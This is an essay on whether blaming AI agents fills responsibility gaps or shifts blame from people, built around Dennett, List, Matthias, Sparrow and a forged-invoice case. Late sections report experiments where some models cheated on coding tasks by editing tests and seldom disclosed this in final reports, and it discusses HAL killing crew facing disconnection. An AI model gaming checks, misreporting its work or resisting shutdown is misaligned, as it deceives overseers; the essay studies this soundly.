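# Whether holding AI agents accountable fills responsibility gaps or shifts blame from humans

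## What it means to hold an AI agent accountable

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as sending messages, running code or moving money, with little step-by-step direction from a person. When an AI agent causes harm, several people are usually involved: a developer who built the system, a deployer who put it to use and set its permissions, and often an operator who supervised it or signed off its work. In both law and everyday morality, blame has mostly fallen on people in these roles. Some philosophers think the agent itself can also be to blame.

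One argument for holding AI agents accountable starts from the idea that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it does best explains its behavior. On this view, such a system acts, so people can hold it to account for its acts whether or not it has conscious experience. Blaming an AI agent might provide a culprit for a harm that otherwise has none, but it might also let developers, deployers and operators escape blame they deserve.

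### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described different ways of predicting what a thing will do, using a chess computer as his example. Someone taking the physical stance works from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing energy through the circuits, which is possible in principle but far too difficult in practice. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. A person who knew the computer's program could follow its instructions to work out its reply to any move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the simpler example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical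 stance.

The intentional stance becomes useful when a system's design is too complicated to follow. Dennett thought that the best chess programs had reached that point by 1971, even for their own designers, and that a human opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational given the rules and goals of chess. In the procedure he set out in his 1981 essay, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Such predictions are riskier than those from the design stance because they assume that the system will do what is sensible, so they fail if it is poorly designed as well as if it breaks down.

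People constantly use this strategy on one another, and it works on most animals. It also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett knew an electrician who protected a water pump by supposing that lightning wants to find the best way to ground. Nobody proposes to hold thermostats or lightning accountable, so anyone who bases accountability on the stance must require more than that it sometimes works. Dennett's test for a true believer is whether the strategy predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". The chess computer also differs from the thermostat because there is no other practical way to predict its moves.

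Dennett's claims about what the intentional stance reveals grew stronger over the decade. In 1971 he wrote that his definition did not say that intentional systems really have beliefs, only that one can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing beliefs to them. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. But having beliefs is not enough for guilt, and Dennett kept the two separate in the 1971 paper. He wrote there that we treat chess computers as having beliefs and goals regardless of whether they are conscious or belong to the community of moral agents. He called the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can consistently take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

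### What makes a system an agent

Blame needs a target, so it requires more than an observer's stance towards a system. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List gives conditions that the system itself must meet to be an intentional agent. It needs representational states, or "beliefs", about how the world is, motivational states, or "desires" and "goals", about what it is trying to bring about, and the ability to act on its environment on the basis of both. List's example is a person who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and walks to the kitchen. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or a brain, and List thinks that robots and well-organised companies can meet it.

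List uses Dennett's stance as a test for these conditions. For Dennett, a system is an intentional system if the stance successfully predicts its behavior, and nothing more is required. List treats that success as good evidence that a system has the relevant states, but distinguishes being interpretable as an agent from being one. This difference could matter in a dispute over an AI agent. If engineers looked inside a system and found nothing that functioned as a goal, List would have a reason to stop calling it an agent, while Dennett would ask only whether the predictions were still accurate.

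List's reason for taking the evidence seriously comes from the study of groups. Economists explain how firms behave, and scholars of international relations explain how states behave, by ascribing goals to them and assuming that they pursue those goals rationally. List argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has the property, much as physicists are justified in believing in electromagnetic fields. The justification is provisional because a better theory might not need the ascription. List applies the same argument to AI and even suggests that a company is a kind of AI system whose hardware is social.

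In *The AI-Stance*, Anna Strasser and Wilby argue that we can take the intentional stance toward a human in any domain, but toward a machine only within the domain it was designed for. Their objection is strongest against narrow systems such as chess computers. It is weaker against an agent that runs on a general-purpose language model, since a company can use the same agent to pay bills and draft contracts. Such an agent may still behave in ways that no sensible set of beliefs and goals would predict.

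### From agency to accountability

An AI agent might be responsible in one sense but not in another. An act is attributable to an agent if it expresses the agent's own attitudes, as a rude remark expresses contempt but a sneeze does not. An agent is answerable if others can sensibly ask why it did what it did and challenge its reasons. It is accountable, in the narrow sense, if others can blame or sanction it. Nobody would fine a four-year-old for snatching a toy, even though the act is attributable to her and she may be able to give her parents a reason for it.

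AI agents meet some of these tests more easily than others. If the intentional stance fits a system well, attributability is fairly easy to establish, because taking that stance means explaining the act by the system's own beliefs and goals. Answerability requires what List, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's term, calls conversability, which means that others can engage with the agent and contest its actions by giving it reasons about what it ought to do. A language model will produce a justification whenever someone asks for one, but the justification may not describe what produced the action, and List did not claim that truly conversable AI systems yet exist. Sanctions raise a different difficulty, because a fine or a prison term presupposes that the offender has something to lose.

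In the broad sense, being accountable means being open to demands for explanation or repair, and to blame or sanctions, for what one did. The demand for explanation usually comes first. Stance-based accountability is the view that this kind of accountability can be extended to AI on the basis of the intentional stance.

1. If treating a system as having beliefs and goals is indispensable for explaining and predicting what it does, the system is an agent, and what it does are its own acts.
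2. Some AI agents are systems of this kind.
3. An agent that causes harm by its own acts is open to demands for explanation, blame, sanction or repair, whether or not it is conscious.
4. So some AI agents are open to those demands.

Philosophers dispute the third premise, that agency of this kind is enough for accountability. List himself also requires the capacity to make moral judgments and respond to them, the information needed to make them, and control over the choice. Even if the conclusion is true, either because the premise is true or because some AI agents also meet these stricter conditions, it wouldn't settle whether people are accountable. An agent can be accountable for a harm while its maker is fully accountable for the same harm, just as two burglars who commit a crime together can each deserve a full sentence.

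List warns against concluding that an AI is responsible merely because there is a responsibility gap. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which hardly any human is responsible, but that does not make the hurricane responsible. Nor does a thing deserve blame just because having someone to blame would be useful. Anyone who defends AI accountability because it would fill a gap still has to show that the AI is the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

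### Dennett on who is to blame

Dennett invented the intentional stance, but he did not treat it as enough for guilt. *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett, 1997) is a chapter about HAL 9000, the computer that kills members of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The MIT Press republished it online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). The chapter begins with mens rea, the "guilty mind" that criminal law requires. The culpable states are purpose, belief and negligence, and none of them requires emotion. Dennett observed that many computer programs already had rudimentary purposes and beliefs.

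Dennett's test case was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He gave the machine credit for the win. Its designers did not find the winning moves, he argued, and deserve congratulation only as Kasparov's teachers do when he wins. If blame worked the same way, the people who built an AI agent would bear only secondary blame when it did harm.

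Dennett argued that moral responsibility also requires higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, which let an agent notice, criticise and revise its own habits. Deep Blue showed little sign of this. HAL, as the film presents him, does have it, so Dennett considered him as one would a human defendant, who might plead insanity, brainwashing or duress. He was inclined to defend HAL on grounds of duress, since the crew had planned to disconnect him. He also remarked that we might blame HAL's trainers if HAL did not understand that disconnection was reversible. On Dennett's account, then, the people who prepared a machine may still be to blame even when the machine itself qualifies for blame.

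His later writing placed the responsibility on those people. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) said that "we're making tools, not colleagues" and that current machines were not agents at all, because nobody could move them by reasons. That description fit his main example, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, better than it fits current language-model agents, which often change course when a user gives them a reason. He also argued that, however capable a robot is, it cannot make a credible promise because it has too little to lose. Confinement would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it as long as its software survived. Dennett wanted society to hold people morally and legally accountable if they encourage others to trust these systems more than is warranted.

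Dennett (2023) went further in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for *The Atlantic* about AI systems that pass for human beings online. The essay's standfirst calls creating them "an immoral act of vandalism" for which companies should be liable. According to *Dennett on AI*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, he wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermarks that would expose such fakes, along with liability "for any misuse of the products (and of the products of their products)". Some readers of the site thought this conflicted with his intentional stance, which seems to make usefulness the test of whether a system has a mind. Another replied that Dennett had never equated a person with an intentional system, which is true of his earlier work. The essay concerns impersonation, so it applies only by analogy to an AI agent that makes a harmful mistake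 under its own name. Across his writings, Dennett allows that a machine could in principle be guilty, but he urges people not to build such machines and to hold makers responsible in the meantime.

### The case of the forged invoice

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to read incoming invoices, match them to its orders and prepare payments. A developer built the model and sold access to it. The company, as deployer, connected the agent to its bank account and let it change suppliers' stored account details. A clerk must approve each payment, and she approves about 400 in an eight-hour day, which gives her about 72 seconds for each. A forged invoice arrives with a real supplier's letterhead and a new account number. The agent accepts it and prepares a payment of $40,000, the clerk approves it, and the money is lost. The supplier, still unpaid, cannot pay its staff that month.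 The forger deserves the most blame, but nobody can find him, and the supplier wants to know who will answer for the payment.

Dennett's three stances explain the same payment differently. From the intentional stance, the agent paid because it believed the invoice was genuine and aimed to settle genuine invoices. From the design stance, the payment went through because the system had no step for confirming new account details with the supplier. The physical stance adds little here, since no hardware failed. The intentional explanation does not rule out the design explanation, which traces the payment back to people. If blame shifts away from them, it must therefore be because of how people use the intentional stance, or what law and institutions build on it.

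List holds humans responsible for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they played certain roles. The clerk, as operator, had an enacting role, but List requires the operator to be "knowing, willing, and uncoerced", and 72 seconds may not have been enough time for the clerk to meet the first condition. The company had an authorizing role, and the developer had a design role. Each role carries duties of care before the system starts work and may carry responsibility after the harm.

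One answer to the supplier is that holding the AI agent accountable fills a responsibility gap. Suppose that the developer tested the model carefully, the company followed the best advice available when it set the permissions, and the clerk checked as well as anyone could. Their combined responsibility may then be less than a human bookkeeper would bear for the same payment. This shortfall is the gap, and the agent would answer for it. The rival answer is that the agent becomes a scapegoat for people who should be held accountable. People decided that one clerk could check 400 payments a day and that software could change account numbers unchecked. If the company can blame the agent, those decisions go unexamined. List, who is open to the first answer, also sees this danger and warns against letting firms delegate risky decisions to AI systems and then hide behind the systems' autonomy. The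 two answers differ on whether the developer, the company and the clerk together already deserve all the blame for the payment.

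## When an AI agent's harm leaves no one responsible

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines would cause harms for which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible. With an ordinary machine, he argued, the user knows how it should behave from the manual or, if there is none, from common knowledge. If the machine behaves that way and does damage, the user is responsible, and if it behaves differently, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. In both cases the person blamed is the one who had control, but sometimes nobody has it. For example, a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth waits 20 minutes for each radio signal to arrive. If she loses the vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

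Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns from the ground it crosses. It drives into a hole because the terrain looked like ground it had crossed easily before. The technician gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered only after it reached Mars. We can set out Matthias's argument in four steps.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
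2. Some machines learn as they work, so when they cause harm they may be following rules that no human gave them.
3. For some of what these machines do, neither the maker nor the user could have predicted or controlled it.
4. So no human is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Matthias supported the third step with a short history of programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect it and correct any mistake, but someone who trains a neural network gets a large table of numbers and can find out what the network will do only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, the machine keeps adjusting itself by trial and error, so even the test results go out of date. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The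 manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but can't prove what a given lift will do on a given afternoon. The system learns partly by making such errors, so the manufacturer can't remove them all.

Most current language-model agents fit the second step less well than the lift does, because their underlying model usually does not change while they work. They still fit the third step, because their developers cannot tell what the model will do by inspecting it, and the agents encounter documents and instructions that no tester has seen.

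### Does negligence fill the gap?

People can be negligent without being able to predict the outcome, so the argument is wrong to conclude that nobody is responsible just because nobody could have predicted the outcome. A driver who reads her phone at the wheel cannot predict whether she will hit anyone, but she knows that reading it makes a crash more likely, and she could put it away. If she kills someone, that knowledge and control are enough for us to blame her for the death as well as for reading her phone.

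Matthias answered this objection mostly in footnotes. He conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but called this a different point from responsibility for the particular wait. He also considered the reply that a maker can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he wrote, that doesn't guarantee against error and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. This standard is too strict, because people who sell drugs or drive cars have no guarantee either, and negligence has always required them to foresee likely kinds of harm. A company that knows its agent accepts one forged invoice in 500 knows enough to decide whether the agent should be able to change account numbers.

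In the forged invoice case, the managers who let software change bank details unchecked controlled that decision and could foresee the kind of loss it might cause. The company did not need to foresee this particular forgery. Criminals often send invoices with altered bank details, and a phone call to the supplier would probably have exposed this one.

Negligence does not cover every case, however. Another of Matthias's examples is a system that checks biopsy images for lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. A false alarm does real harm to a healthy patient. But the designers chose the less dangerous kind of error, and a clinic with no pathologist could reasonably prefer an imperfect diagnosis to none. If everyone also warned the patient about false alarms, it's hard to say anyone was careless.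 Matthias described such a case as one in which society accepts a risky technology because its benefits outweigh its risks. The negligence objection therefore removes many cases, perhaps most, from his responsibility gap, but leaves those in which people took a reasonable risk and had bad luck.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI attacks deliberately, not because of a targeting error or confusion about its orders. Its reasons might be that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes. Sparrow asked whom we should try instead, and ruled out the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine.

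*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's summary of why each candidate for responsibility is ruled out. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to hold its designers responsible. If we insist that the officer who ordered its use is responsible, we will sometimes hold him entirely responsible for actions he could not control. We cannot hold the machine responsible because we cannot punish it. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for each death in it, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He concluded that it would be unethical to send such weapons to war. Matthias, by contrast, thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to find some way to live with the gap.

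Sparrow's argument, unlike Matthias's, depends on the premise that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This premise matters to anyone who wants to hold AI agents accountable, because if an AI agent's acts are its own, the premise would excuse every human involved. But we don't accept it for human agents. An officer who sends out a soldier he knows has shot prisoners shares the blame when the soldier shoots more, even though the soldier chose to do it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly replies that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

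In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for the robots' actions in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This would not make a general blameworthy for a bombing she could not foresee, but it may still satisfy Sparrow, who wrote that someone should accept responsibility for a death "or be capable of being held responsible" for it. If Sparrow is right that it is wrong to deploy a weapon when nobody will be responsible for its killings, then a commander who knows this and deploys it anyway does wrong, and we can blame him for that.

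Sparrow thought requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for some time, but he expected combat to eventually become too fast for human approval. The invoice clerk's position is different because the company has kept her in place but given her little time to judge each payment.

### Four kinds of gap

Being responsible can mean deserving blame, owing someone an explanation or having a job to do. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of gap on this basis. It also argues that even a system that does not learn can create a gap. A car crash may involve a driver, a carmaker, several software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, a standards body and a licensing agency. Even without AI, large organisations can leave each person with a good excuse, which political theorists call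 the problem of many hands.

Matthias described a culpability gap, in which nobody is blameworthy because nobody had the necessary intention, knowledge or control. The invoice case as first described probably has no such gap, because the company's managers were careless. There might be one if everyone involved had taken proper care.

A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their reasons to those who ask. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system and cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient. The supplier would probably face this gap whether or not anyone was to blame. The clerk can say that the payment looked normal but not why the agent accepted the new account number, and the agent's own explanation may be unreliable. Detailed logs and a confirmation step would let her explain more.

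Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their decisions to a public forum. The company is private, so this kind of gap doesn't arise. If a city council used the same agent to pay its suppliers, and the developer kept secret how the agent worked, councillors might be unable to explain to voters where the money went.

An active responsibility gap exists when, before any harm happens, the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Suppose the developer assumed its customers would confirm new account numbers, while the company assumed the agent did, so nobody took on the job. Failing to ask who would do the checking was careless, so the active responsibility gap excuses no one and can be the reason there is no gap in culpability.

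Of the four gaps, only the culpability gap leaves a harm with no one to blame, so it is the only one an AI agent could fill by being blameworthy. An agent might help with moral accountability if it could accurately explain what it did. But it cannot relieve the company of its duty to decide who checks new account numbers.

### Five ways to deny the gap

Some philosophers accept that sometimes nobody is to blame but deny that this is a special problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) attributes to Peter Königs the view that existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty about responsibility remains. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon) describes a similar strategy in the literature, on which we should classify these cases as accidents and regard our wish to punish someone as misguided. This works well for the late lift. Nobody thinks that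 a landslide creates a responsibility gap, and a lift that has learned a poor waiting position seems closer to a landslide than to a crime. The strategy is less convincing for the surrendering soldiers. Their relatives know that the aircraft bombed the soldiers for reasons that would be monstrous in a pilot. The case looks like a wrong instead of an accident because the intentional stance fits the machine so well. If the machine nevertheless cannot deserve blame, the relatives are mistaken to blame it, though they may still be right to ask who deployed it.

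A second way to deny the gap starts from what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to an older one about whether we hold people responsible because they are responsible, or they are responsible because we hold them so. The philosopher Peter Strawson defended the second view in 1962, basing responsibility on reactions such as resentment and gratitude. If he was right, a society that settles on holding deployers responsible for their agents' mistakes has no gap to fill. Oimann and Tollon found no author who accepts Strawson's view and also believes in the gap. They also give the standard objection to his view, that young children would not become morally responsible if most people started blaming them. Strawson's followers reply that the reaction must also be fitting. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) treats anger at a car for breaking down as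 obviously unfitting, and examines whether anger at AI systems is too. But if blame must be fitting, anyone who denies the gap this way must explain why it is fitting to blame a careful deployer, and a defender of the gap will say it isn't.

Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap. As Tibebu and Shemtaga describe it, he proposes a corrective, forward-looking kind of responsibility. In the invoice case, this would mean asking who should pay the supplier and prevent a repeat. The company can do both, which gives the supplier most of what he needs but leaves open whether anyone deserves blame for what already happened.

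In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that we face too many responsible people rather than a gap. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every precaution. The driver would show contempt for the parents if he dismissed the death as bad luck. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care. Kiener bases this on John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy does not disappear. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, a driver who tried and failed to avoid hitting anyone has a reason to do the next best thing. When a self-driving lorry kills someone, its engineers, testers,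 compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have to answer for the death, because they may all have contributed to it and had duties to prevent it.

Kiener means answerability, not blameworthiness. A driver who has shown that he took care can avoid blame and still owe the parents an answer. So Kiener's argument can succeed while Matthias's culpability gap remains. Some philosophers reject even the claim about answerability. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver isn't answerable because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment of his. In the invoice case, Kiener's view would let the supplier demand an answer from the developer, the company and the clerk if each contributed to the payment and had a duty to guard against forgeries. None of them could refuse to answer by pointing to the agent or to one another.

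The last denial concerns Sparrow's half-agent, a machine too autonomous for its makers to be blamed but not autonomous enough to take the blame itself. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that there are no half-agents. Either a system can treat certain limits as absolute and stop when it is about to cross one, or it is an instrument. Sarma thinks that language models trained on human feedback are instruments because their training combines all values into a single score and rewards the highest total. If so, the gap that a half-agent seems to create does not exist, and people are mistaken when they call the model an agent. Sarma's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it had answered that they were.

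The inference from a system's training to its agency is doubtful. A single score may shape a system without making it compare everything on a single scale. Natural selection shaped humans by reproductive success alone, yet some humans refuse to lie no matter what they would gain or lose. Even if Sarma is right, the argument affects only Sparrow's version of the gap. Matthias set aside the question of whether machines are really intelligent, because the gap he described concerns the human side of the relationship. Anyone would call his lift an instrument, yet he argued that nobody was responsible for the wait.

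### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that, for some combinations of people and AI agents, no fair division of responsibility exists. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and impose four axioms:

- An agent has a share only if its actions made a difference to the probability of the outcome.
- An agent's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew.
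- At least one agent has a share above some minimum.
- The shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies only where people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. Each AI agent in the loop has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If the lowest score is Λ, then according to the proof, nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of responsibility among *n* members can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This total is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, so some responsibility is left over. In a loop of three members where the lowest score is 0.7, each can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves a tenth unassigned.

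In the invoice case, the agent prepares payments and the clerk approves them, so they form a loop only if the agent also adapts to her approvals. In that two-member loop, with a score of 0.6, the clerk and the agent could each bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, leaving at least 0.2 unassigned. The agent's share is already counted, so on these axioms holding the agent accountable would not close the gap.

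The axioms fit real cases badly. If responsibility is capped at the probability of the outcome, someone who fires into a crowd with a one-in-ten chance of killing somebody could bear at most a tenth of the responsibility for the death. That would create a gap even with no AI involved. The requirement that shares add up to 1 treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, although several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves point to legal rules that make each of several defendants liable for an entire harm, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

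A more serious limitation here is that the proof covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. It therefore excludes the engineers who built the agent and the manager who gave the clerk 400 payments a day, even though the manager could have changed the outcome by halving the clerk's workload. The proof also assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, so the claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold is weaker than it looks.

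Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated systems, but say this checks only the model's internal consistency. They chose the autonomy scores in their hospital and trading examples themselves, and both examples fell below the threshold. The theorem shows precisely what follows if foresight limits responsibility as strictly as Matthias supposed, but gives no independent reason to accept that limit.

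### Sorting the cases

To find out whether a harm has left a responsibility gap, it helps to look for people at fault before considering the machine. Some harms have a culpable human, meaning someone who intended the harm or took an unreasonable risk of it. In the case of the forged invoice, both the forger and the managers who let software change account numbers unchecked are culpable. The forger remains culpable even though nobody can find them.

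For other harms, many people are each partly to blame. Suppose the developer mentioned the agent's weakness with forged letterheads only deep in its documentation, a manager skimmed the documentation, and the clerk noticed the new account number but didn't question it. Each made a small mistake, so they share the blame, though it is difficult to divide and it would be unfair to hold any one of them responsible for the whole loss.

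True responsibility gaps arise only in the remaining cases, where no human is culpable. Suppose the invoice case had no forger, and the agent instead confused two suppliers with nearly identical names and paid a genuine invoice to the wrong one. The developer had tested for such errors, the company had added a sensible check, and the clerk had plenty of time and used it well. All three may owe the supplier an answer in Kiener's sense, but none deserves blame. Even then, the case is a gap only if the harm calls for someone to be responsible, which is more plausible for a death than for a payment the company can simply make again.

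Matthias thought such cases were becoming more common and would continue to as learning machines spread. Sparrow expected them to be typical of fully autonomous weapons but left open whether any existing weapon was autonomous in that sense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI gives people new and legitimate excuses, but they consider the problem older than AI and do not estimate how often it arises. Those who think negligence or ordinary responsibility covers these harms expect few or no true gaps, while those who would call the harms accidents can accept that there are many gaps but deny that this matters. Tibebu and Shemtaga believe many current AI agents fall below their threshold. Between 6.9% and 27.2% of randomly generated systems with high autonomy exceeded it, depending on how large a share they required at least one agent to bear.

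None of these works counts real incidents. True gaps should be rare in work such as paying invoices, because people have long known which precautions to take and anyone who skips one is negligent. Gaps are more likely where an agent does something new and nobody yet knows what reasonable care involves.

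## What blaming an AI agent can achieve

Blaming an AI agent might do some good even when no human deserves blame, as in the mix-up between two suppliers with similar names. Blaming a wrongdoer may get him to behave better, give him a chance to explain himself, show support for the victim and help people decide how far to trust him again. If blaming an AI agent could do some of this, people would have a reason to blame it even before settling whether it deserves blame.

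Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, defend this idea. Their argument has four steps.

1. Blame does several valuable things.
2. If blaming things of a certain kind would still do enough of them, we have a pro tanto reason to blame things of that kind.
3. Blaming AI systems that have beliefs and goals in List's sense would still do enough of them.
4. So we have a pro tanto reason to blame those AI systems.

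A pro tanto reason counts in favour of doing something, but other reasons can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go, but a burst pipe at home may outweigh it. So Altehenger and Menges do not claim that we ought, all things considered, to blame AI systems. They leave retribution out of the argument because they doubt both that harming the guilty is good in itself and that blame could harm a present-day AI system.

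Blaming an AI system is also easier to justify if blame can't harm it, since undeserved blame is unfair to people largely because it hurts them. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming the system may draw attention away from a human culprit, and that this could outweigh their reason for blaming it.

The second step requires only that blaming an AI system would do some good. If blaming the company that uses the system would do the same good better, there is still a reason to blame the system, but a weak one. How much the argument supports therefore depends on who has to act for blame to serve each of its functions, and on whether the AI system has to be the target.

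### Changing behaviour

Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame could change what an AI system does. The system might register complaints and alert a human supervisor, who would alter its priorities if the complaints seemed justified. Or the system might itself learn from the complaints, after training on a large database of examples of blame. They see no obstacle in principle to either, and they think AI systems could even take blame better than people, who often look for someone else to accuse or fail to act on a lesson they have learned.

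Today's language-model agents mostly depend on people to make a correction last. If the clerk tells the agent that it was wrong to accept a new account number, her rebuke becomes part of the text it is working from and may affect what it does for the rest of the session. The correction doesn't carry over to the next session unless the agent's instructions or stored notes include it. For a more lasting change, the company has to rewrite the instructions or narrow the agent's permissions, or the developer has to train a new version.

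An experiment on cheating suggests that clear instructions matter more than disapproval. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told each model to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also that they would accept a task only when every test passed, so no task could be completed honestly. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of their attempts, either by editing the tests or by writing code to fit the faulty one.

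In some attempts, the researchers told the models that they had already failed repeatedly, threatened to shut them down, or announced that a human auditor would review every change. None of this had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers later added one sentence explaining that the specification took priority over a contradictory test. Seven models then made 280 attempts without cheating.

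The experiment did not test blame directly, because the pressure came before the cheating, but it is a reason to doubt that a rebuke is the best tool. A company that wants its agent to stop accepting altered bank details would do better to require a phone call for each new account number, or to remove the agent's permission to change bank details. Blame needs to reach the people who can put these safeguards in place, so blaming the company should work at least as well as blaming the agent. The clerk may still correct the agent when she catches an error halfway through a task, but she can do that without blaming it.

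### Moral conversation

Blame often starts a conversation. If you tell a friend that her joke about you was mean, she can explain what she meant, learn how it sounded and apologise. Altehenger and Menges doubted that AI systems could yet take part in such a conversation, because even the designers could not tell why a system reached one conclusion instead of another. They thought language models such as ChatGPT could not explain their decisions either, and were unsure whether a model could ask for or receive forgiveness.

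Researchers have since measured how far models' explanations of their own behaviour are faithful, meaning true to the process that produced it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a certain patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

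(*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without).

For example, if predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, so the score is 0.25.

The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their own explanations also helped the predicting models more than explanations of the same answers by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

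An explanation can also be accurate by coincidence. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore ask whether the process that produces a model's decision also produces its report. They trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much one of them cared about noise and price in a washing machine. Partway through training, the model's choices correlated well with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports of those preferences correlated poorly with its choices (0.25). After more training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Inside the model, the parts used for deciding and reporting overlapped more in the versions that reported accurately. So a model can do a task well while describing badly how it does it, and researchers may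 be able to detect this without relying on its reports. The test covered only simple preferences in a narrow setting, so the results may not apply to an agent's reasons for accepting an invoice.

Developers may be able to improve on this. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when models are trained to explain their own behaviour, their explanations can keep track of that behaviour even when it drifts from what their training examples described. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, partly because asking a model for an explanation can change its decision and models tend to tell people what they want to hear. This tendency is a particular problem for blame, since an agent may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true.

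The models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment noted the conflict between test and specification in their reasoning in 95% of cases, but clearly disclosed it in their final reports in 27%. Someone who read the reasoning would therefore have learned much more than someone who read only the final report.

The doubts that Altehenger and Menges had in 2024 are therefore too sweeping, but some remain. If the supplier asks the agent why it accepted the forged invoice, the answer is some evidence, though he shouldn't rely on it alone. People at the company would again have to check it, for example by giving the agent similar invoices with one detail changed and seeing which ones it accepts.

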